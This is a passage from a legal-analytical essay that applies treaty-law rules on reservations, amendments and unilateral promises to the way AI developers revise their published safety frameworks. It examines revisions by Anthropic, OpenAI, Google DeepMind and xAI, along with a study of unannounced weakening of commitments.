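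The dissenters added that the majority would have been wrong to hear the complaint even if the reservation was invalid. The Human Rights Committee's general comment had described severance as the normal result, which implies exceptions. In their view, Trinidad and Tobago showed that it would not be a party without the reservation when it left the treaty and rejoined within the day to add it. If the reservation was void, the state was not a party, and the Committee had no power over the case.

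The dissent in *Kennedy* is convincing on this last point. In *Belilos* the state accepted that it was bound by the treaty even if its declaration was invalid, and in *Loizidou* the Court could at least argue that Turkey had accepted the risk that its restrictions would be struck out. The majority in *Kennedy* had no comparable evidence and did not look for any.

### Consent

The main objection to severance, which all three governments raised in 1995, is that it binds a state to something the state expressly refused. Lauterpacht had made the point more carefully in a 1959 dissent at the International Court of Justice, in a case about a condition on the Court's jurisdiction. He argued that a court may not disregard a state's condition and still hold the state to the main obligation if the state would have been wholly unwilling to accept that obligation without the condition.

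Supporters of severance answer that the state also chose to ratify a treaty that limited the reservations it could make. Pellet cites the scholar Ryan Goodman's argument that a state's reservations describe its ideal terms, which may be more than it needs to join. Many governments would rather drop a minor reservation than leave a treaty they have publicly supported.

A ruling that a state with an invalid reservation never joined the treaty would also cause practical problems. Years may pass before anyone finds the reservation invalid, and in the meantime the state has acted as a party and the others have treated it as one. The ruling would cast doubt on everything done under the treaty in that time.

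The two sides disagree about a fact, namely what the state would have done if it had known that its reservation would fail. Lauterpacht's rule applies only if the reservation was an essential condition, and Goodman's argument applies only if it was not. Governments seldom reveal whether a reservation is essential, and once a dispute starts they have a motive to say that every one is.

When the evidence of a state's intention is unclear, the outcome depends on which presumption applies. Britain's position in 1995 implies that a state with an invalid reservation is not bound by the provision concerned unless it agrees to be. The human rights treaty bodies moved towards the opposite presumption, and in 2007 a meeting of these bodies endorsed the view that such a state remains a party without its reservation unless a contrary intention is "incontrovertibly established". This view is more cautious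 than the Committee's reasoning in *Kennedy* because it makes the state's intention relevant.

### The Commission's compromise

The International Law Commission adopted a presumption of this kind in its 2011 Guide. In the Centre for International Law's text, guidelines 4.5.1 to 4.5.3 work as follows:

- An invalid reservation is null and void and has no legal effect.
- This does not depend on whether other states accept it or object, although a state that considers a reservation invalid should object with reasons as soon as possible.
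- Whether the reserving state is bound by the treaty depends on its intention. Unless it has expressed a contrary intention, or someone establishes one by other means, it is a party without the benefit of the reservation.
- The state may declare at any time that it does not intend to be bound without the reservation.
- If a treaty body has expressed the view that the reservation is invalid, the state should make any such declaration within twelve months of that assessment.

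If the sea treaty's monitoring committee finds Arvia's exemption invalid on 1 March 2035, Arvia is presumed to be bound by the full dumping ban. If it would rather leave the treaty than comply, it should announce this by 1 March 2036. This twelve-month deadline is a recommendation, and the guideline sets no penalty for missing it.

The Guide rejects the second result, so Arvia cannot remain a party and keep its plants outside the ban. It must either accept the whole treaty or not be a party, and if it does nothing, it is bound by the whole treaty. It is fair to put this burden on Arvia, because it created the uncertainty and can end it with a letter.

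The presumption was partly a proposal for new law. Georg Nolte, a member of the International Law Commission, pointed this out in a Commission debate, citing the draft commentary, which described it that way. Pellet had acknowledged in 2010 that neither the Vienna Conventions nor customary law established it.

His 2010 draft was also stricter with the reserving state. It listed evidence of the state's intention, including the reservation's wording, the state's statements when negotiating and ratifying, and its later conduct. He advised caution about anything the state said later, especially in litigation. The final text dropped the list and let the state declare its intention "at any time". Under that wording, Turkey's argument in *Loizidou* might well have succeeded, since Turkey told the Court plainly that it did not accept jurisdiction without its limits. Trinidad and Tobago would have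 had an even stronger case in *Kennedy*.

The change respects consent, but it gives an advantage to states that break the rules on reservations. The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no withdrawal clause, so a state that joined without reservations has no ready way to leave, while the guideline, read literally, lets a state with an invalid reservation announce that it is not bound. The guideline does not specify whether such an announcement takes effect from the date of ratification or only from the day the state makes it.

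### Leaving the treaty

Trinidad and Tobago responded to the decision in *Kennedy* by leaving the complaints procedure. It withdrew from the Optional Protocol for the second time on 27 March 2000, less than five months after the decision. The withdrawal took effect on 27 June, and the country did not rejoin.

After the withdrawal, the Human Rights Committee could still deal with complaints that prisoners had already filed. In *Evans v. Trinidad and Tobago* (2003), for example, it decided a complaint dated November 1999. But no one in the country could file a new complaint, although the country's duties under the Covenant continued. Under the reservation, everyone except prisoners sentenced to death had been able to complain. Severing the reservation was meant to widen protection, but within a year there was less protection than before. The decision to sever may not have been the only cause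 of the withdrawal, since the government had been unhappy with the procedure since at least 1998.

Leaving the American Convention took longer because it required a year's notice. Trinidad and Tobago gave notice on 26 May 1998, the day it left and rejoined the Protocol. The Inter-American Commission filed Hilaire's case on 25 May 1999, one day before the year ended. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that it had jurisdiction because the facts occurred before the withdrawal took effect. Without the notice period, the government could have left before the case reached the Court.

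Switzerland and Turkey remained in the European Convention after losing their cases. Leaving would have put their membership in the Council of Europe at risk, which would have been much worse for them than losing a reservation.

These cases suggest that voiding a reservation changes a state's behavior only if the state stays bound by the treaty and cannot easily leave. If leaving is easy, the ruling still has some value, because the state must give up the treaty openly and can no longer claim to be a party on terms that defeat its purpose. But the people the treaty protects may then lose more than the reservation had taken from them. The same could happen if a reviewer voided a change to a safety framework and the developer were free to withdraw the whole framework the next day, without the three months' notice that Trinidad and Tobago had to give.

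## Is revising a safety framework like making a reservation?

Calder, a hypothetical AI developer, publishes a safety framework. In it, Calder promises to test every new model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon, to hold back any model that fails until safeguards are working, and to publish the results within thirty days. Two years later, without giving a reason, Calder issues a second edition that promises only to "consider" holding a model back.

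Calder's revision resembles Arvia's exemption for its chemical plants. Calder and Arvia each reduce their own duties unilaterally, keep the rest of the document and still get credit for having made a commitment. An outsider would naturally ask whether the main promise survives, and Article 19(c) of the Vienna Convention applies a similar test to reservations. Nobody appears to have proposed judging developers' revisions by that test, or by the international rules on unilateral promises by states, so this comparison is an original argument by analogy, not settled law.

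### Time, authorship and the missing parties

A state makes a reservation when it joins a treaty, but Calder changed its framework two years after adopting it. The nearest thing to a reservation would have been a limit in the first edition, such as an exclusion for models used only inside the company.

The difference in timing affects how lenient a reviewer should be. When Arvia joins with a reservation, its neighbours get a partial promise where they had none before. The majority at the International Court of Justice tolerated reservations in 1951 largely because it wanted as many states as possible to join. Calder has already made its commitment, so its revision takes away something outsiders had. But Calder may have learned in two years that one of its tests does not work, and a good rule would let it act on that.

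Authorship is a bigger problem. Twenty states wrote the sea treaty, and Arvia's reservation leaves the text unchanged, so anyone can compare the exemption with it. Calder's second edition, however, replaces the first. If a reviewer compares each edition only with the one before, Calder can abandon a promise over five editions without ever making a large change. Calder can also rewrite the purpose clause in the same revision that drops the promise, whereas Arvia cannot edit the treaty's preamble. A reviewer would then have to take the purpose from an earlier edition, and treaty law gives no guidance on which one.

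Sole authorship also gives Calder its best argument against the analogy. Treaty law sets no object and purpose limit on changes that all the parties make together. The parties may amend a treaty by agreement under Article 39 of the Vienna Convention, and under Article 54 they may end it at any time if they all consent, after consulting any other states that have agreed to be bound. The International Law Commission observed in 2010 that the parties' right to change a treaty by agreement has no time limit. If Calder is the only party to its framework, its revision is equivalent to a unanimous amendment, and the test does not apply.

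Article 37 is an exception to the argument's assumption that only the parties have a protected interest. If the parties to a treaty give a right to a state outside it, and intend that the right cannot be revoked or modified without that state's consent, they may not later do either without it. Suppose the sea treaty promised the monthly test results to a downstream country that never joined. The twenty parties might not be able to cancel that promise by agreeing among themselves.

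Employees, customers, governments and the public are in a similar position towards Calder. The parallel holds only if Calder meant to make them a commitment it could not withdraw. A developer that calls its policy a living document, as Anthropic does, suggests that it means to remain free to change it.

A safety framework also has no other parties who could accept a change or object to it. When Bermark stays silent for twelve months, it has at least received formal notice and had a right to object. Public silence after Calder posts a new edition is much weaker evidence of consent, because most of the people affected will never hear of the change.

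### Reciprocity, binding force and the right to amend

Under Article 21, Bermark may relax its own duty towards Arvia to match Arvia's reservation. Calder's rivals owe Calder no testing, so its revision does not release them from any duty. They may still copy the revision if they fear losing customers to a less cautious company, but the resulting loss falls mainly on the public and does little to discourage Calder.

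A safety framework is more like a human rights treaty than a trade treaty in that the people who lose when a developer weakens it have no say in the change. The analogy between revisions and reservations is strongest here, because reciprocity restrains neither framework revisions nor reservations to human rights treaties.

The analogy is much weaker on binding force. Article 26 requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith once it is in force, so if a court strikes out Arvia's exemption and holds it to the whole treaty, Arvia has a legal duty to stop dumping. If a reviewer declares Calder's revision void, the first edition comes back, but Calder is no more obliged to follow it than before. A few laws now attach duties to published frameworks, and where they apply, the result depends on the law. Elsewhere, "void" could mean only that outsiders should keep judging Calder by its old promise.

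Calder's framework probably also contains a sentence allowing the company to update it. The analogy could survive this, because even when a treaty generally permits reservations to a provision, they must still pass the object and purpose test, and a reviewer could treat a general power to update in the same way. Calder could then change its tests, deadlines and procedures, but could not remove the promise that gives the framework its purpose. This reading would be hard to defend if Calder had written that it may drop any commitment for any reason, though readers of the first edition would then have known that they could not rely on it much.

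### Treaty rules for later changes

Treaty law has separate rules for states that change their position or conduct after negotiating a treaty, and some of these rules fit Calder's revision better than Article 19(c) does.

| Rule | Situation | Uses object and purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines 2.3 and 2.3.1 | A state already bound by a treaty makes a late reservation | No |
| Guideline 2.3.4 | A state widens a reservation it made earlier | No |
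| Article 41(1)(b)(ii) | Some of the parties agree to change the treaty between themselves | Yes |
| Article 60(3)(b) | A party commits a material breach | Yes, as "object or purpose" |
| Article 18 | A state has signed but is not yet a party | Yes |

**Late reservations.** Under guideline 2.3 in the Centre for International Law's text of the Guide, a state may make a reservation after consenting to be bound only if no other contracting state opposes its doing so, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The other states normally have twelve months from notification to oppose it. Suppose Arvia ratified the sea treaty without reservations in 2030 and tries to exempt its chemical plants in 2036. If Cestria alone opposes the late reservation in time, Arvia gets no exemption, even in relation to the states that didn't oppose it. If no state opposes it, each has another twelve months to object to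 the exemption itself (guideline 2.3.2). The exemption would presumably still have to pass the object and purpose test.

Cestria can block the exemption without showing that it is harmful. It could block even a trivial change, because Arvia has already given its promise and may not take back part of it alone. Similarly, under Article 44, a state that withdraws from a treaty must normally leave all of it. The rule on late reservations probably explains why Trinidad and Tobago left the Optional Protocol in 1998 and rejoined the same day. Any other party could have blocked a late reservation, but a state that rejoins can make a new one.

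In Calder's case, this rule would be useless if only another party could oppose the revision, because there is no other party. If any employee or rival could block it, the rule would be unworkable, because Calder could never correct a bad test. The League of Nations' unanimity rule had the same defect. Before the rule could be applied, somebody would have to decide whose opposition counts.

The same procedure applies when a state tries to widen an existing reservation. Suppose Arvia joined with an exemption for one plant and later tries to extend it to ten. Under guideline 2.3.4, if a single state opposes the extension, the original exemption remains unchanged. Arvia goes back to terms it chose itself, so nobody has to guess whether it would have joined on other terms, the question that divided courts and governments over severance. Calder could likewise go back to the first edition of its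 framework, which it wrote itself.

In a commentary on an earlier draft, the International Law Commission recorded that a minority of its members feared this rule would encourage states to widen their reservations. It added that the Council of Europe's established practice seemed to be to prohibit widening altogether.

Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state may withdraw a reservation at any time, in whole or in part, without anyone's consent. After a partial withdrawal, other parties may raise new objections to the remaining reservation only if the withdrawal has a discriminatory effect. Similarly, a developer could be free to strengthen its framework and face review only when it weakens a commitment.

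It is harder to tell whether a change to a framework strengthens or weakens it, though. A reservation moves a state either closer to the full treaty or further from it. If Calder replaces a two-week test before release with continuous monitoring afterwards, whether the new commitment is stronger depends on how well the monitoring works and how much harm a model could do before anyone noticed.

**Changes between some of the parties.** Article 41 is the closest thing in the Convention to a purpose test for later changes. Two or more parties may modify a treaty between themselves if the treaty provides for this. If the treaty neither provides for the change nor prohibits it, the change must meet two conditions:

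- It must not affect the other parties' enjoyment of their rights or performance of their obligations.
- It must not touch a provision that has to stay intact if the parties are to carry out the treaty's overall object and purpose effectively.

In the second case the states must also tell the others that they intend to make the agreement and what it would change. Arvia and Bermark could agree to exchange their own test results every three months while still sending them to everyone else monthly. They could not agree to let each other dump toxic waste, because the waste would reach the other states and the ban is the reason for the treaty.

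The article would fit a case in which several developers made a joint commitment and two of them later agreed to relax it between themselves. It does not fit Calder's case, because Calder is acting alone. The article's conditions could still help a reviewer, because they cover the interests of outsiders and the core of the document.

Article 60, on material breach, concerns a party's conduct rather than the text of its commitments. A party commits a material breach if it repudiates the treaty in a way the Convention does not allow, or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose". Read literally, the second test depends on how important the provision is, not how serious the violation is. A reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose only if it affects an important provision and also damages the treaty's reason for being.

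The usual remedy for a material breach would harm AI safety. The other parties may be able to suspend the treaty, and if they all agree, they may end it. If Calder skipped its biological tests, nobody should want its rivals to respond by skipping theirs. Article 60 excludes this remedy for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties.

Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The same duty applies to a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty not yet in force, as long as entry into force is not unduly delayed.

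A similar duty would make sense between the day a developer announces a commitment and the day it takes effect. If Calder announces in March that it will test every model released from June onwards, it should not rush out an untested model in May. A state that has only signed a treaty can end its duty by openly renouncing the treaty, and Calder could likewise openly cancel its announcement, but neither could take credit for a commitment while making it pointless.

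The guidelines on late and widened reservations cover the situation most like Calder's, in which a party that is already bound tries to reduce its own duties. They do not use the object and purpose test, because treaty law leaves the decision to the other parties. Calder has no other parties, so a reviewer who applied the test to its revision would be using it as a substitute for them.

### Promises that one state makes alone

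International law also has rules for unilateral promises. In May 1973 Australia sued France at the International Court of Justice to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France did not take part in the case, but in June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground tests once that summer's series was over. In a note to New Zealand, France added that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events".

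The president told a press conference in July that the round would be the last, without that qualification. In October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone pointed out that he had left out the earlier qualification, he confirmed that he had.

Australia's attorney-general told the Senate in September that the French foreign minister's latest statement fell "far short of an undertaking", but the International Court of Justice (1974) disagreed. It held that a state is bound by its public statement if it intends to be, even if no other state accepts the promise, replies to it or gives anything in return. The judges read the French statements as a whole and gave most weight to the president's. They reasoned that France must have expected other states to rely on its words, and concluded that it was legally obliged to end atmospheric tests.

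The Court added that nobody could read into this promise an "arbitrary power of reconsideration". By nine votes to six, it held that Australia's claim no longer had any object, because Australia had obtained what it wanted. It also left Australia free to return to the Court if the basis of the judgment were affected.

It is surprising that the International Court of Justice found a binding promise in a series of public remarks, because it also said that statements limiting a state's freedom should be interpreted restrictively. Even Australia, the state with the most to gain from a promise, did not think the remarks amounted to one. The Court was more cautious in two 1986 cases, Nicaragua's case against the United States and the boundary dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali. In both, it found nothing in the declarations or their circumstances to show that a state had intended to bind itself.

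In 2006, the International Law Commission summarised the law on states' unilateral promises in ten Guiding Principles. It left out reservations because treaty law already regulates them closely. A state makes both promises and reservations on its own, but different rules apply to each.

Under Principle 7, a declaration creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific, and any doubt about their scope counts in favour of the state that made it. Principle 10 deals with changes of mind. A state may not arbitrarily revoke a declaration that has created legal obligations, and anyone judging whether a revocation is arbitrary should consider:

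- any specific terms in the declaration about revoking it;
- how far those to whom the state owes the obligations have relied on them;
- how far there has been a fundamental change in the circumstances.

The Commission described this list as open-ended. It also explained that a state keeps the power to end or amend its promise, and that the principle rules out only arbitrary use of that power.

These rules fit Calder's position much better than the law on reservations does, because Calder wrote its promise alone, published it to everyone and received no promise in return. A reviewer could also follow the Court and read Calder's statements together. If the chief executive told a parliamentary committee that Calder would never release a model that failed its tests, that would help show what the framework meant. A junior employee's remarks at a conference would count for much less, since under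 Principle 4 a declaration binds a state only if the person making it has the authority to bind it.

The main obstacle is intention, because a developer that calls its framework voluntary and says it expects to revise it has given poor evidence that it meant to bind itself legally. France's supposed power to reconsider was at most implied, whereas Calder's is probably in writing, which would count in Calder's favour under Principle 10 but not necessarily decide the matter. If Calder wrote that it would revise the framework "as the science of testing improves", it gave a specific ground for revision and could not easily use that sentence to justify dropping a promise for commercial reasons.

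Reliance can be difficult to prove. The Commission referred to people who have relied on a declaration in good faith and changed position to their detriment or suffered some other harm. A researcher might have turned down another job because of Calder's promise, or a legislature might have postponed a law. Each would have to show that the promise caused the decision and that Calder owed the promise to them. The Court avoided the second difficulty in 1974 by finding that France had made its promise to the international community as a whole.

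Calder might argue that circumstances have changed because less careful rivals have overtaken it. The Commission allowed this ground only within the strict limits of Article 62. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must remove an essential basis of their consent and radically transform what they still have to do. Competition would rarely qualify, because a developer entering a crowded industry can foresee that its rivals may be less cautious.

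### Incompatible or arbitrary?

The two standards can give different answers. The table applies each to three further revisions Calder might make to its first edition, assuming for the sake of argument that its promises are binding.

| Calder's revision | Is it incompatible with the framework's purpose? | Is it an arbitrary revocation? |
|---|---|---|
| It replaces a faulty biological test with a better one and publishes its reasons | No | No |
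| It cancels the thirty-day publication deadline without explanation, the day before embarrassing results are due | Probably not, since the deadline is not essential | Yes |
| An unforeseen war breaks out, and after consulting the public it drops the promise to hold back unsafe models | Yes | Possibly not |

The object and purpose test concerns what remains of the framework after the change. A reviewer does not have to establish Calder's motives, which is an advantage because motives are hard to prove. But the test allows small changes made in bad faith, and a change that gives up an essential promise fails even if Calder has an excellent reason for it.

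The rule against arbitrary revocation concerns the reasons for a change and its effect on people who relied on the promise. It allows for learning and emergencies, which matter in a fast-moving field, but a company with good lawyers can nearly always produce a reason. The rule also does not rank commitments by importance, so a reviewer who used it alone might demand as much justification for moving a deadline as for abandoning the central promise.

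For a document with one author, the rule against arbitrary revocation is the better starting point because it does not require treating the public as a party to a treaty. The framework's object and purpose can then determine how strong the developer's reasons for a change must be. Calder could move a deadline for ordinary administrative reasons, but it would need very strong reasons to give up a promise the framework exists to make. Neither body of law contains this combined standard. Under it, Calder's change from "hold back" to "consider" would fail because the company weakened its most important promise and gave no reason.

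## The test applied to actual framework revisions

Calder's revision was easy to judge because the framework had one obvious purpose and the company gave no reason for the change. Real frameworks are longer, and their developers often give reasons for revising them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most instructive case because version 3.0 (February 2026) changed both the company's main promise and the policy's stated purpose.

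### What Anthropic's policy is for

Under guideline 3.1.5.1, an interpreter starts with the text, particularly its title and preamble, and may then turn to drafting history and later practice.

The title "Responsible Scaling Policy" does little to settle the policy's object and purpose. "Scaling" is the industry's word for building larger and more capable models, so the title implies that the company will keep building them, but it leaves open whether being responsible could ever mean stopping.

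In the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite, Anthropic describes the policy as a public promise not to build or release models "capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its safety and security measures keep the risks at an acceptable level. The promise appears in both the summary and the introduction. In the changelog for the 2024 edition, Anthropic also says it is maintaining this commitment.

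In the next sentence of the introduction, Anthropic lists several broader purposes: to give its staff a procedure for investigating and reducing risks, to inform the public of its plans, and, it hopes, to offer a model for other companies and for regulators. None of these requires the company to stop. A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer created a serious risk for the world by passing a danger threshold, or being about to, without equivalent protections.

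The drafting statements mostly favour a broad purpose. The 2023 launch post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, presented the policy as a set of protocols "to help us manage the risks" of developing more capable AI. Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had earlier helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of such policies. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives three original goals: to make developers work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that could feed into regulation, and to build agreement about the risks. He writes that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal".

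Karnofsky published this on the day of the change, which he had spent about a year pushing for. The European Court of Human Rights gave little weight to what Turkey said about its intentions once the dispute in *Loizidou* had begun, and a reviewer should be similarly careful here. But Karnofsky quotes METR's original post on these policies, which suggested an exception for cautious developers whose rivals rush ahead. The post is better evidence because METR wrote it long before anyone had to defend version 3.0. He also concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that the company was responsible for this impression.

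Anthropic's later practice fits either view. In May 2025 it switched on its stricter "ASL-3" protections because it could no longer show that the risk from biological and chemical misuse was low, though it couldn't show that the risk was high either. This was cautious, and the policy required it. But Anthropic also reports that it could put these protections in place at reasonable cost, so we can't tell from this episode whether it would have stopped if the cost had been too high.

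Two readings of the purpose are therefore defensible:

- **The safeguards reading:** the policy exists to ensure that Anthropic never trains or releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.
- **The overall-risk reading:** the policy exists to lower the total risk of a catastrophe from AI while Anthropic keeps developing it.

The safeguards reading fits version 2.2 better because it is almost a paraphrase of the company's description. However, the footnote and most of the drafting statements support the overall-risk reading.

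Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the old description and calls the policy a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". It sets out how the company aims to ensure that its models' benefits exceed their costs for the world at large. This purpose is even broader than the overall-risk reading, since a company could accept a higher risk of catastrophe in return for large enough benefits. Version 3.4, the newest edition in Zhu's September 2026 collection, has the same wording.

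A reviewer has to take the purpose from the version that Anthropic was changing. If the reviewer took it from version 3.0, almost anything in version 3.0 would pass.

### The removal of the pause commitment

Version 2.2 let Anthropic use interim measures when it could not immediately provide the ASL-3 protections a model needed, as long as those measures gave the same level of assurance. If they fell short, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It would also pause training any model at least as capable as one that required ASL-3 security until that security was in place. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the strongest restrictions.

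Version 3.0 has two narrower duties to delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
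- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay as needed to match their overall reduction of risk.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that no company could meet the highest security requirements alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher standards so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's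 intended spirit.

Under the safeguards reading, the pause meets the first two of the three conditions in guideline 3.1.5. It is an essential element, because without it nothing happens when safeguards are missing, and it is necessary to the general tenor of a policy built on the word "unless". It is harder to say whether removing the pause impairs the policy's reason for being, because the footnote on competitors had already made the promise conditional. GovAI points this out, and also thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused in any case.

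But the two editions produce different results when the facts are uncertain. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model without the required safeguards and cannot tell how careful its nearest rival is. Under version 2.2, the restrictions applied unless the company invoked the footnote. To do that, it had to conclude that a rival's conduct posed a serious risk to the world, acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it lacks the evidence that either duty requires. Version 3.0 thus changes the default from stopping to continuing, and AI companies are normally uncertain about their rivals. On the safeguards reading, the removal is incompatible with the framework's object and purpose.

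GovAI correctly observes that Anthropic did not lower any existing mitigation, and this matters. The company still commits itself, whatever its rivals do, to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against biological and chemical misuse. But the change still fails the test under the safeguards reading, because Anthropic made the pause promise for a time when safeguards would be missing, and that time had not come. Similarly, Arvia's neighbours would have good reason to object if it reserved the right to start dumping, even if it currently dumped nothing.

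Critics of the revision make a similar distinction. They accept that a "living document" will change, but say they expected better tests and different safeguards, not the removal of the rule that dangerous capabilities trigger a halt. Many of them supported such policies because of this rule, and some say that people chose jobs because of it. GovAI reports a loss of trust among readers who had taken the commitment as binding, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

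The result changes under the overall-risk reading. A pause is then only a means of reducing risk, and if Anthropic is right about its rivals, pausing alone could increase the danger. Version 3.0 also added requirements that the company publish a roadmap of safety goals, against which it will grade itself, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. GovAI's researchers disliked the revision at first but became more positive after studying these additions. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a commitment the company won't honor.

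They also thought that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. Whether the change impairs the framework's purpose therefore depends on how rivals and governments would respond if Anthropic stopped, which the test gives no way to predict. An objector has to show that the change impairs the purpose, and nobody can show this with confidence, so the removal probably passes.

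Anthropic has since softened the change slightly. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks pausing is appropriate, and in version 3.4 it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its specific commitments do not cover. Neither statement alters the verdicts, because neither requires Anthropic to pause.

Anthropic does better than Calder under the combined standard, which requires a developer to have very strong reasons for giving up a central promise. Anthropic explained itself publicly and acted before keeping the promise had begun to harm the company. However, it had planned for careless competitors in a footnote, so they were not an unforeseen change of circumstances.

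### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

Each of the other developers' frameworks has its own purposes, which a full review would establish separately. But all of them connect dangerous capabilities to safeguards, so the two readings can serve as approximations.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system at the framework's "High" or "Critical" level without comparable protections. Zhu records that OpenAI announced this clause in its changelog.

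The clause is hard to defend under the safeguards reading. A model that can break into well-protected computer systems does not become less dangerous when a rival releases another one. OpenAI may never use the clause, but lawyers assess a reservation by what it permits, and the possibility that OpenAI will use it is no longer remote now that Astra has met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The clause would pass if it let OpenAI reduce only those protections it did not need to keep the risk acceptable.

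Under the overall-risk reading, the clause makes sense for a single developer. If attackers can already use a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's stronger protections prevent less harm than before. The reasoning works less well when every developer adopts it. Suppose three developers have such clauses and a fourth releases an unprotected model. The first relaxes its safeguards because of the fourth, the second because two models are now poorly protected, and the third because there are three. Each adds little to the danger, but attackers now have four poorly protected models to choose from. A reviewer who considers one framework at a time would approve every step. According to Zhu, Google DeepMind also introduced a provision in 2025 that lets it consider risk relative to competitors in its release decisions.

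Version 2.0 of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set a threshold for models that had accelerated AI development, or could do so, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 (September 2025), which DeepMind said "sharpened" its definitions, removed the "2x" example and replaced "2020-2024 rates" with "historical rates".

A number within a threshold may not be an essential element, even though the threshold itself is. The deleted number was only an example, introduced by "e.g.", and Zhu's coding rules normally treat such examples as illustrations that a developer may change without altering the commitment. Zhu still counts the deletion as a weakening, because the number gave the threshold a definite meaning.

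DeepMind may also have had an honest reason to delete the doubling figure. Anthropic used a similar doubling in version 3.0 of its own policy, and within six weeks it had to explain that it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. It revised the definition again in July and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But Anthropic responded by writing a longer definition, whereas DeepMind removed the figure. Without a figure, outsiders can hardly show that a model has passed the threshold. The nearest treaty rule is the one on vague reservations, under which the other parties would first ask for an explanation.

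A smaller edit in the same sentence may matter more. The old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, while the new one covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. Read literally, the new threshold requires the stricter safeguards only after the acceleration has happened. This is hard to reconcile with the safeguards reading, which requires protection to be in place beforehand.

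**xAI's external testers.** In a draft framework of February 2025, xAI committed to external red-teaming, in which outside specialists try to break its safeguards. The company replaced this commitment in its August 2025 edition. Zhu codes the new text as weaker because it changes who does the testing. xAI published no account of this or any other revision.

Outside testing is valuable because a company has reasons not to look too hard for its own failures. Still, both readings concern whether the safeguards work, and a rigorous internal team could establish that. The change therefore probably passes, though this would be much more doubtful if the framework's stated purpose were to let the public verify the company's claims. The change would do badly under the rule against arbitrary revocation because xAI gave no reason for it. xAI could answer that the earlier text was a draft, so it had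 promised nothing yet, and that states do not make reservations to drafts.

Zhu also gives the example of a developer that renumbers its capability levels but leaves the duties attached to them unchanged. This is not a material change and passes the test however the test is read, just as a statement that a state attaches to a treaty is not a reservation if it leaves the state's duties unchanged. A reviewer only needs to check that each level kept its safeguards under its new number.

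The last column of the table gives each developer's newest edition in Zhu's September 2026 collection.

| Revision | Safeguards reading | Overall-risk reading | Newest edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic removes its unilateral pause commitment | Incompatible | Probably compatible, depending on how rivals would behave | Version 3.4, July 2026; Anthropic may pause but has no general duty to |
| OpenAI may adjust safeguards if a rival lacks them | Incompatible unless the clause has an adequate floor | Compatible alone, doubtful if all developers do the same | Version 2, April 2025; OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026 |
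| DeepMind deletes "2x" from a threshold | Probably compatible, but it should explain the new wording | Compatible | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| xAI replaces external red-team testing | Probably compatible | Probably compatible | June 2026 edition |
| A developer renumbers its levels | Compatible | Compatible | Not applicable |

How the purpose is read makes no difference to the result for the renumbering and little for the xAI change. It decides the result for Anthropic's revision and may decide it for OpenAI's, the two that people most want a standard to judge. The reading also mattered for the Genocide Convention, where a broader statement of the purpose helped the reserving state.

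### How many changes go unannounced

These examples are a small selection. Zhu's study gives a better idea of how common such changes are and how easily an outsider could find them. It found that 75 percent of material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

Zhu compared successive editions one commitment at a time. A commitment was any statement binding the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". For each commitment in the older edition, Zhu looked for a counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A commitment counted as relocated if it now appeared only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. Zhu put new commitments in a separate category.

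The twelve pairs of editions produced 710 entries, roughly 540 of which were existing commitments. Developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 of these commitments, more than two-fifths, and left about as many materially unchanged.

Zhu then read each developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and asked whether somebody who read only that would know that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. Eight of the twelve pairs had such an account, and the four without one were all xAI's. For 64 percent of the 392 material changes in those eight pairs, including additions, the reader would not have known. The accounts did not mention 30 percent of the changes, and for another 34 percent they named the general area without making clear what had happened to the commitment.

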